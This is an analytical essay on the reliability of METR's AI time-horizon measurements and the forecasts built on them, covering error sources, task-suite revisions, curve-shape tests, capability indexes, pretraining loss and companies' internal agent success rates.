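A uniform error still affects forecasts of when models will reach a given level. If every measured time horizon is twice the true value, models will reach that level one doubling time later than the trend line predicts. This delay is seven months at the rate METR first reported, and about half as long at more recent rates.

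### Which errors tilt the line

Here are the main known errors, sorted by what they do to the measured rate:

| Error | Effect on 50% time horizons | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|
| All human times too long or too short by one factor | Same for every model | Unaffected |
| Penalty on the slope, since corrected | Raised strong models, lowered weak ones | Too fast |
| Logistic curve's sensitivity to failures on easy tasks | Raises the strongest models most | Too fast |
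| Random errors in the human times | Raise only the strongest models | Too fast |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | Lowers time horizons generally | Little affected |
| Stronger baseliners on harder tasks | Lowers the strongest models most | Too slow |
| Too few long tasks | Leaves the strongest models with no firm upper limit | Could be either |

The three errors in the table that make progress look too fast do so because they matter most for models near the end of the task suite, which are usually the newest. For example, METR's March note (2026) corrected for noisy human times, which cut Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36% but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5.

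Errors in a recent model's time horizon affect claims that progress has sped up in the past year much more than claims about the past three years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a TH1.1 time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released almost 35 months later, has one of 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. Cutting Opus 4.6's time horizon by 36% leaves 7.0 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. If the trend starts instead at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a time horizon of one hour and came out eleven and a half months before Opus 4.6, the same cut changes the doubling time from 3.2 months to 3.9.

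Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the longer trend. In the November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed attempts raised the models' estimates by 28% to 47%. Even if the smallest increase had applied to the weakest models and the largest to the strongest, the gap between the two ends of the trend line would have grown by only a fifth of a doubling.

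ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias that would arise if stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. METR's procedure could produce this bias even if METR assigned people to tasks at random, because it averages only the successful times. Nearly everyone completes an easy task, but the people who finish a hard one are probably the better engineers. Suppose that, for this reason, an average engineer would need twice the listed time on tasks of several hours but exactly the listed time on tasks of a few minutes. METR's figures give 6.5 doublings in about 32 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. With this correction there would be 7.5, and the doubling time would fall from 151 days to 131, a larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's variations.

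Witkin suspects that specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones, which would support the opposite conclusion. Settling this would require records of who attempted which task, preferably with the same people timed on both short and long tasks.

### What happened when METR changed the tasks

METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 works as a natural experiment. METR enlarged the task suite, which gained 17 long tasks, and switched its testing software from Vivaria to Inspect. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST. METR had left them out of the original paper, but they later passed its quality checks.

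METR published these changes in the 50% time horizons, here in minutes:

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time that is 21% shorter means 26% more doublings per year. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in a year from tenfold to seventeenfold.

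METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 got shorter in January, and most of that change may come from lower scores for old models. Between the first GPT-4, by then almost three years old, and Opus 4.5, there are 5.7 doublings on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1. About four fifths of the difference comes from GPT-4's lower score on TH1.1, and one fifth from Opus 4.5's higher one.

The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days in both versions. Both lines start from the same TH1 estimates for the three oldest models, so this match is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If testing those models on the new suite lowered their estimates, as it did for GPT-4, the TH1.1 line for the whole period would be steeper too.

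The software accounts for part of the change. METR ran three models on both suites with both systems, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. The last column is a rough doubling time calculated from GPT-4o and o3 alone, which OpenAI released 11 months apart:

| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 min | 56 min | 94 min | 101 days |
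| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 min | 59 min | 78 min | 91 days |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 min | 56 min | 116 min | 79 days |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 min | 57 min | 119 min | 74 days |

Changing the tasks shortens this doubling time by about 20 days with either software system, while changing the software shortens it by five to ten days. METR also attributes the revisions mainly to the tasks and to random noise in the runs. Two models are too few to measure a trend, and GPT-4o's new figures are rounded to whole minutes, but the comparison shows that the apparent rate of progress can change by a quarter even when the models stay the same.

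The new doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of theirs. A change that reaches the edge of the interval is surprisingly large when so many tasks are the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 shared tasks, more than two thirds of the new suite, and 1,707 shared runs, and warns against treating the two releases as independent replications.

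METR's explanation is that the new tasks, which it selected without rigid criteria, probably differ slightly from the old ones in their distribution of difficulty, and so in their underlying trend. If so, the estimates of 165 days and 131 days can both be right, each for its own set of tasks. METR considers the new suite better overall and accepts that it measures something different.

The pool of tasks can affect the measured rate of progress even when the models are the same. Suppose the leading models' log odds of success on any fixed task rise by g each month, and that each doubling of a task's human time lowers the log odds by b. The time horizon then doubles every b/g months. If METR switches to tasks whose difficulty rises 20% more slowly with human time, b falls by 20%, and so does the doubling time.

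The same reasoning applies within a suite if b is not constant. In the fit by Nguyen and Fithian, b is close to zero for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, and trends that begin in 2023 or early 2024 begin with models in that range. Because Kinniment and colleagues changed the task set again for TH2, a different doubling time on TH2 doesn't by itself show that progress sped up or slowed down.

The choice of starting date changes the doubling time more than any of these revisions. In TH1.1, the doubling time is 196 days for the trend since 2019 and 89 days for the trend since 2024. Either progress has accelerated or a straight line is the wrong shape for the whole period. Jonas Moss tried to find out whether METR's data are sufficient to determine the right shape.

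### Moss's test of the trend's shape

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss estimated the AI models' abilities and their trend together in one Bayesian model. The Bayesian model starts with assumed ranges for the unknowns and updates them using the recorded passes and failures.

A task's difficulty is a linear function of the logarithm of its human time, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Each task, rather than each AI model, has its own slope, which sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model's ability depends on its release date, plus a random part, because models released on the same day may not be equally good.

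Moss fitted four curves for the growth of ability: a linear one, which corresponds to a constant doubling time; a quadratic one, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-shaped "saturating" one, which levels off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, judged by how well they predicted left-out results and how closely their predicted success rates matched the observed ones. The linear fit gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

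Their forecasts were much less alike. These are the average dates at which the leading models' 50% time horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% ranges:

| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
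| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures forecasters use it as a threshold for an AI that can automate coding.

A straight trend and a curved one are hard to tell apart because a bend that greatly changes the forecast can be small within a few years of data. Suppose that over two and a half years the rate of progress rises steadily from one doubling every six months to one every three. The best-fitting straight line misses this curve by at most 0.42 of a doubling, a factor of about 1.3, at the two ends. METR's uncertainty intervals for single models often extend a factor of two in each direction, and the models also scatter around the trend because some are better than others released at the same time. But if both the curve and the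 line are extended three years past the end of the data, the curve is seven doublings above the line, a factor of about 130.

Moss's forecasts depend heavily on which curve shape one thought likely beforehand. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the estimate of that date implied by Moss's starting assumptions. The power law was slightly more informative and gave no support to slowing growth.

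Thomas Kwa of METR replied that Moss had left out the older models, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that over the whole period a straight line and a power law with slight acceleration would fit best, and the other shapes would fit badly. Moss then updated the article, adding GPT-5.2 to the main analysis and refitting all four shapes to the combined TH1 and TH1.1 data. They still fitted about equally well, but none closely fitted a visible bend just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moss thought it was probably better to use only the newer data anyway.

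Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted a bent trend and accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which Moss had treated as exact. The fit placed the bend in early 2024, with growth more than seven times as steep afterwards. In a comparison with a straight line, a model-weighting method gave the bent trend 64% of the weight, but the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit calls the result a lean rather than a clear win. Assuming larger errors in the experts' time estimates didn't change the result much.

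The dispute over Moss's 80% time horizons has less bearing on the rate of progress. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's figures for a typical task and for average success differ by a factor of about 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that implies a delay of 20 months, which matches Moss's linear forecast. There, the 80% time horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for average success. The delay in reaching 125 years is also 20 months. In the quadratic forecast the delay is only 10 or 11 months, because faster growth completes the same number of doublings sooner. A 26-fold disagreement about the current 80% time horizon therefore moves these forecasts by less than two years.

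### Measuring models against human reliability

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, gives the fastest doubling time anyone has drawn from these data, 1.9 months. It gets this figure by changing the success threshold. METR requires a model to succeed on half its attempts, however long the task is. But people also fail more often on longer tasks. On METR's own curve for its baseliners, they succeed 50% of the time at 98 minutes and 22% of the time at 16 hours. The post therefore uses the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the baseliners, which is where the two success curves cross.

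GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of 2.3 hours, but its curve stayed above the human curve until 4.5 hours. For models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the post's new measure doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% time horizon doubled every 6.8 months.

The crossing point becomes unstable when the curves have nearly the same slope. Write each curve as a − bx, where x is the number of doublings above one minute and the result is the log odds of success. With subscript h for the humans, the curves cross at

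x = (a − a_h)/(b − b_h)

As a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator shrinks towards zero. Halving the gap between the slopes doubles x, which can move the crossing from 2⁸ minutes (about four hours) to 2¹⁶ minutes (about a month and a half). The measure can therefore accelerate sharply while the models improve steadily.

The slope for Opus 4.5 was 0.40 and the baseliners' was 0.38. Their intercepts differed by about 0.76, so the curves cross where x is roughly 0.76/0.02, or 38 doublings. With unrounded numbers, the post puts the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the previous leader. On 444-billion-minute tasks, both curves predict success about once in 200,000 attempts, so being "as reliable as a human" there would mean very little.

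The number is also very sensitive to the human slope. With nothing else changed, a slope of 0.37 would put the crossing at roughly 40 million minutes, which is less than a century, and a slope of 0.39 would put it at a 23-digit number of minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion figure seriously and recalculates it for hypothetical baseliners who succeed at half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. Opus 4.5's crossing then drops to 36 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

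Stronger baseliners are a realistic possibility, because METR has said that its baseliners had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues that imperfect human data are still a better standard for "human level" than a fixed 50% that no human data support. That is a reasonable argument for measuring human reliability properly, but the existing curve is still not accurate enough for a calculation that divides by a difference of 0.02.

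One commenter suspected that Opus 4.5's result came from unexpected failures on tasks well below its time horizon. The objection is serious because such failures flatten a model's curve, bringing it closer to the human one. According to the post, Opus 4.5 was indeed somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the latest GPT-5 models. Doing worse on easy tasks could therefore have contributed to its crossing point being a billion times higher. The post also predates METR's correction of a slope penalty that had flattened the models' curves further.

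The post argues that the new measure is growing faster than exponentially and will become infinite once a model's slope matches the human one. A curve of that kind fitted the data far better than an exponential, although this result depended on which early models were included. When fitted to data from before Opus 4.5, the curve became infinite in September 2026 for METR's actual baseliners and in April 2027 for hypothetical baseliners who succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks. Extrapolating the models' slopes directly gave a date of about 2029, but that trend explained only about 30% of the variation between models.

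## Attempts to measure above the old limit

METR published TH2 on November 20, 2026, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated publicly available models on the TH1.1 and TH2 tasks together and found that the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year. TH1.1 alone had given doubling times of 4.3 months for models released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024, so the new figure falls between the earlier two. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because both calculations include the TH1.1 tasks.

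TH2 also has open-ended tasks that no program can score. Other researchers have tried scales with no task-length limit, including combined benchmark scores, a model's accuracy at predicting text, and companies' records of what their AI agents get done.

### What longer tasks fix, and what they make worse

Longer tasks are useful mainly because strong models fail some of them, and those failures set an upper limit on the models' time horizons that TH1.1 could no longer provide.

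Longer tasks can also help choose between curves. On 40 independent 300-hour tasks, the logistic curve with a separate slope would predict about five passes for Claude Opus 4.6, while the Weibull curve would predict about one.

Figures for how long tasks take humans become less reliable as the tasks get longer. METR already relied on estimates for most of the long tasks in TH1.1, and few people will spend several weeks on a baseline, so a suite of much longer tasks has to rely on estimates even more. If experts consistently overestimate or underestimate the time very long projects take, adding more such tasks will not correct the error.

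Such a habit would also change the measured rate of progress, because only the newest models' time horizons depend much on the longest tasks. Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months, and the time horizon of the leading model from a year earlier is accurate. The measured doubling time over that year would be 2.8 months if the estimated times doubled the newest model's time horizon, and 5.1 months if they halved it. The variations ErnestScribbler tried hardly changed the doubling time, but they don't cover an error confined to the longest tasks.

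*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, urged METR to spend more money on long tasks. METR staff explained in replies why these tasks are hard to make. One wrote that the incomplete set of baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours is also not self-contained, so it is hard to turn into a test with clear instructions and a fair score.

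METR had already tried one way around this with the research group Epoch AI. One task in their benchmark, MirrorCode, is to reimplement a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit. Epoch believed this would take an engineer weeks, and Opus 4.6 did it alone. According to a METR researcher, MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of the tasks in METR's suite, and models seem to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

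Another idea in the replies is to have AI models estimate how long tasks would take people, after calibrating the models on tasks with known human times. This would be much cheaper than human baselines. But few of the longest tasks have known human times, so the models would have to extrapolate too. A language model might also rate a task as long because language models often fail at it, in which case the time estimates would partly reflect the AI ability they are meant to help measure.

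### Tasks that people have to judge

In one of the open-ended tasks, models design a new AI evaluation, which METR's researchers then score. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored the arguments less well than people did.

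In the same summary, METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true only if a design can just clear the bar and still be of no use to METR. The rating also depends on where the judges set the bar.

Automatic scoring always gives the same answer the same mark, but human judges disagree with one another, and the same judge may be stricter on another day. Judges will understate progress if their standards rise as models improve, and overstate it if fluent writing impresses them too easily. Every attempt also takes an expert's time, so METR can't easily run thousands of them.

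Scores for philosophical arguments are even harder to check because there is no answer key. If the standard is agreement with human experts, a model loses marks for identifying a flaw the experts missed.

Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" rank models but don't show how far apart they are, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from two such ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

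METR still has good reason to include these tasks, because a suite made only of checkable tasks would overstate progress on the parts of a researcher's job that are hard to check. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts and works best where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success may take months to confirm. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called METR's move towards more creative evaluations a welcome change.

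### When a long task is many short ones

Even perfectly accurate human completion times might not measure difficulty for very long tasks. Cotra argues that people can divide up longer work more easily.

Two people can hardly share the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. An eight-hour task such as writing a simple browser game can be split, but the parts keep affecting each other, so one person working alone is probably fastest. In a month-long project, however, a team can write a design document and then have one person work on the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. Work that takes several person-years nearly always has to be divided this way.

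A year-long software project may be a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each, just as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. Cotra thinks a mathematician's year of struggle with one hard conjecture might be a real year-long task, but that few other year-long projects are. A commenter on the April post went further and said a 16-hour task is basically two eight-hour tasks.

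If this is right, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on software projects of any size. Some agents would be managers who assign pieces of work, and others would do the work and keep careful records.

As a rough calculation, suppose a six-month project consists of 12 parts of 80 hours each, and an agent completes each part half the time. If one failure ruins the project, the agent will finish it about once in 4,096 tries. If the agent can reliably check each part and try it up to seven times, it will finish the project 91% of the time. The time a human would need for the project and the agent's success rate per attempt are the same in both cases.

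Retries help this much only if failures are mostly random. Repeated attempts at one task tend to end the same way, so an agent that fails one part may keep failing it. Many projects also lack reliable checks.

Cotra doubts that full decomposition will work. People benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs this understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation than human teams would, so Cotra thinks full decomposition could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

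A METR colleague of Cotra's has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team of people would need. In the simplest model, a project has W hours of work, of which S hours have to happen one after another, and n people share the rest equally. The team then needs

S + (W − S)/n

hours. Take two projects of 1,000 hours each and a team of 20. If only 40 hours have to happen in sequence, the team needs 88 hours. If 500 do, it needs 525. METR's present scale would treat these projects as equally hard.

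Team time would nearly match the old scale for one-hour tasks, which can't be divided, but it would compress the scale for long tasks. Progress at the top would then look slower, because a model that went from 100-hour to 1,000-hour projects might gain much less in team time. The measure also depends on how large and well organized the team is. It would not make baselines cheaper, since 1,000 hours of work at $50 an hour costs $50,000 however many people share it.

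### Combined indexes

An index avoids task length by combining scores from different tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts models on a single capability scale using many benchmarks. The underlying method is again item response theory. If model m has capability C and benchmark b has difficulty D, the predicted score is

σ(a(C − D))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The fit estimates all three from the scores. When models saturate one benchmark, a harder one can take over, as long as some models have taken both. Nobody has to estimate how long anything takes a person.

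The drawback is that the scale has no natural unit. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that claims about exponential growth or big leaps need an interval scale, on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but no measure of AI capability is known to work this way.

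Equal gains in raw benchmark score don't represent equal gains in capability. On the logistic curve σ with slope a = 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%. Item response theory corrects for this by assuming that the σ curve is right. A different curve, with the capability scale stretched to match, could predict the same scores equally well. The models would stay in the same order, but progress that is steady on one scale could be accelerating on the other.

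Several forecasters have tried to estimate time horizons from index scores. They take models that have both an index score and a METR time horizon, fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the time horizon, and use it to estimate a newer model's time horizon. This is quick and needs no new tasks, but any errors in the original time horizons affect the line. There were also no reliable time horizons above the TH1.1 limit to check it against. The two forecasts for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 and 87 hours, came from different indexes and are 2.4 doublings apart, or almost nine months of progress at the TH2 rate.

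A close fit between index scores and time horizons doesn't show that the horizons are the right length. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's published figures match their ability scores almost perfectly, even where the conversion into minutes is off. An index is another ability score, so it should also match the time horizons whether or not their lengths are accurate.

Indexes are better at detecting changes in the pace of progress, although the cause of a change can be hard to identify. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models alone. Scores for Anthropic's models accelerated similarly in late 2025, and those models then took the lead.

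Some people attributed the second speed-up to AI agents helping with AI development. nostalgebraist suspects that it was the same speed-up as the first, happening later at another company, since each company sped up once, by a factor of two, and the overall frontier did not speed up fourfold. Trend lines through the leading models, including METR's, can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they switch from one company to another whenever the lead changes.

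The choice of benchmarks can also affect whether AI progress appears to accelerate. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It found none on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that models take without external tools, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. An index built mostly from easily checked benchmarks would miss any such difference.

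### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different kind of series in November 2026. A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, across a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining. The loss is the average of

−log p

over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, and if it always gives it 60%, the loss is 0.51. The same quantity is also called log-perplexity.

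Measuring loss doesn't require human completion times, pass marks or judges, and nearly every token of the test text adds information. Loss has no task-length limit. It can't fall forever, because part of any text is unpredictable, but nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code held out from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

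A fall of 0.156 in loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises by 17%. The data give no way to convert this into tasks completed or hours of human work, so loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast.

The break may also have an ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that it coincides with Spud, an OpenAI model from around March 2026. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described Spud as two years of research coming together at once. According to gw, it was also common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during the previous two years. In a few quick steps, OpenAI could have fixed that problem, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks any alternative has to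 improve on it, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

Averaging the improvement over the delay makes the break look much smaller. If the new rate held from February to November 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.16 from February 2024 to November 2026, an average of 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the earlier rate. Even 2.7 may be too high, because the delay would also have slowed the earlier rate. If the delay explains the break, the recent pace would be partly a one-off, and extrapolating it would be a mistake.

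METR has since tried to explain why ECI and MCI, a capability measure in its November update, don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but on a benchmark the model can often write pages of reasoning before it answers. A model with a much better loss might therefore gain less than expected if it makes poorer use of that extra text. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less than its usual reports.

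In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore make a model much better at long tasks without changing its pretraining loss.

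Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set limits as well as to track progress. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Also, a loss measured on one company's private code is not comparable with a loss on another company's text, because some text is easier to predict and models can divide the same text into different tokens.

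### Success on real work inside companies

Loss is the furthest of these measures from useful work. At the other extreme, a company can record how often its agents complete the tasks employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looks at how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where their performance remains uneven.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If those two kinds of task are about equally long, the gap corresponds to a 57-fold difference in time horizon with a slope of 0.6, or 11-fold with a slope of 1. A single figure for "real work" therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

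Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to argue against forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam converts ECI scores into METR time horizons and compares them with the companies' figures. At 80% success, the converted time horizons are 33 times OpenAI's for the same models and 41 times Google's.

Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the leading model on September 1. This is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, so the companies' 80% time horizons must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they don't compare one company's models with a stronger model.

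Twelve minutes is hard to square with OpenAI's announcement two months earlier. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) said that the company had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But both can be true. A curve that passes through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours has a slope of just under 0.6, close to the one METR's data gave for Opus 4.6. It predicts 50% success at a little over two hours and about 20% at 24 hours. An agent like that would complete some three-day tasks and fail most of them. (This assumes that the two OpenAI figures describe the same agents and similar work.)

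### Why the benchmark and company figures differ

Naam's main explanation is that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks. A program has to be able to mark the result, so the messier parts of a job are left out of the test. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Different kinds of work can easily produce a gap this large, since METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

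The human times may also be based on different kinds of people. METR's times are for a skilled newcomer to the code, while an OpenAI researcher estimating how long a job would take probably imagines a colleague who already knows it. If the companies use employees' times, and employees are 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers, as METR's own maintainers were, the 33-fold gap would shrink to a factor of about two to seven.

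Some of the work employees assign may also be impossible. An experiment might rest on a wrong idea, or the agent might not have access to a file it needs. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, but an office produces new ones every day. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections critics have raised. With a slope of 0.6, they would shorten the time horizons by these amounts:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
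|---|---|---|
| 5% | −16% | −38% |
| 10% | −31% | −69% |
| 15% | −45% | −90% |
| 20% | −57% | none |

If 15% of assigned tasks were impossible, the 80% time horizon would fall to a tenth of its value and the 50% time horizon to about half. A comparison at 80% is therefore the most likely to make agents look bad at real work. But the cause of a failure may not matter much to someone deciding whether to let an agent do a job unsupervised.

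The converted time horizons in Naam's ratio are also uncertain, because they depend on extending a line that relates index scores to hours. For Mythos Preview, two such conversions differed by a factor of more than five. With an error that large, a ratio of 33 could be anywhere from about 6 to 180.

So the company data show that a time horizon from METR's suite can't be read as the length of job an agent will reliably finish in an office, though they don't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. If the ratio stayed at 33, real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or 18 months at the TH2 rate.

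Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon on internal work rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. A growing ratio would be a far more serious problem for the forecasts than a fixed delay. But four months is a short period, and the tasks changed along with the agents. OpenAI reported in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. If employees respond to better agents by giving them messier jobs of the same length, the measured time horizon will rise too slowly. OpenAI could check this by giving its October agents a sample of June's tasks.

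## Whether the measurement error can be bounded

The 95% confidence intervals on METR's chart don't cover all of these errors. They bound only sampling error, under some assumptions about where the tasks come from. Bounds on the known systematic errors are only as good as the estimates of their size. The only guide to errors that nobody has found yet is the track record, and the record of other sciences isn't encouraging.

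### What a 95% interval covers

METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa explained in METR's January note that the lower end means 2.5% of the results are below 1 hour 49 minutes when the code redraws the tasks at random.

Reading the interval as a range for the true time horizon requires assuming that METR's tasks were drawn at random from a defined population, which they weren't. Kwa says that the population is "not super well-defined" and that benchmark developers mostly build tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. Such tasks could be unusually hard for models available at the time, or unusually easy for later ones.

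Redrawing also can't add anything the suite lacks. Every task is self-contained, and none involves going back and forth with a person, so being hopeless at such exchanges would not widen a model's interval.

METR uses the same human times and the same kind of curve for every redrawn suite, so the interval doesn't account for errors in either. Nguyen and Fithian add that the fit assumes independent attempts, an assumption they call "certainly wrong". Redrawing whole families accounts for links between related tasks only where METR has put those tasks in the same family. If two families depend on the same skill, the interval is too narrow.

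The change from TH1 to TH1.1 was a rough test of the intervals. METR published both estimates for seven models, and six of the new estimates are inside the old intervals. The exception is the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is below its old range of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. If the suites had no tasks in common, the two estimates would have independent sampling errors, and about one new estimate in six would miss the old interval by chance, which is close to the one in seven observed. Misses should have been rarer than one in six, because more than two thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old one.

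### How far sensitivity analysis goes

To study errors that the bootstrap leaves out, an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption, repeating the calculation and seeing how much the result changes. Barry does this many times in a March note for METR. Dropping the 66 very short SWAA tasks, or ignoring family size in the weights, changes the time horizons by less than 10%. Other choices, such as the choice of curve, can lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about a third.

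A sensitivity analysis shows what an error of a given size would do, but somebody has to supply the size. ErnestScribbler found that a shared error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and that factor was the assumed size of the error. Halving the assumed error on the logarithmic scale would have given a factor of 1.5, and doubling it would have given 5.3.

Barry's 36% cut to Opus 4.6's time horizon, which corrects for random noise, has a similar weakness because it depends on an estimate of the amount of noise. Under Barry's formula, the cut would be about 20% if the noise variance were half as large and 59% if it were twice as large.

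It can be more useful to ask how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. METR's figures show time horizons doubling every 4.5 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. If the true doubling time were seven months, METR would have overstated Opus 4.6's time horizon relative to GPT-4's by a factor of between six and seven. None of the known errors is that large by itself. A much smaller error would overturn the claim that Opus 4.6's time horizon is longer than an eight-hour working day, which would be false if the human completion times were all 50% too long.

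In the January note, Kwa makes a similar argument about the trend. The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length shouldn't change the doubling time much. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham objected that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Both can be right, since such an error distorts a one-year trend far more than a six-year one.

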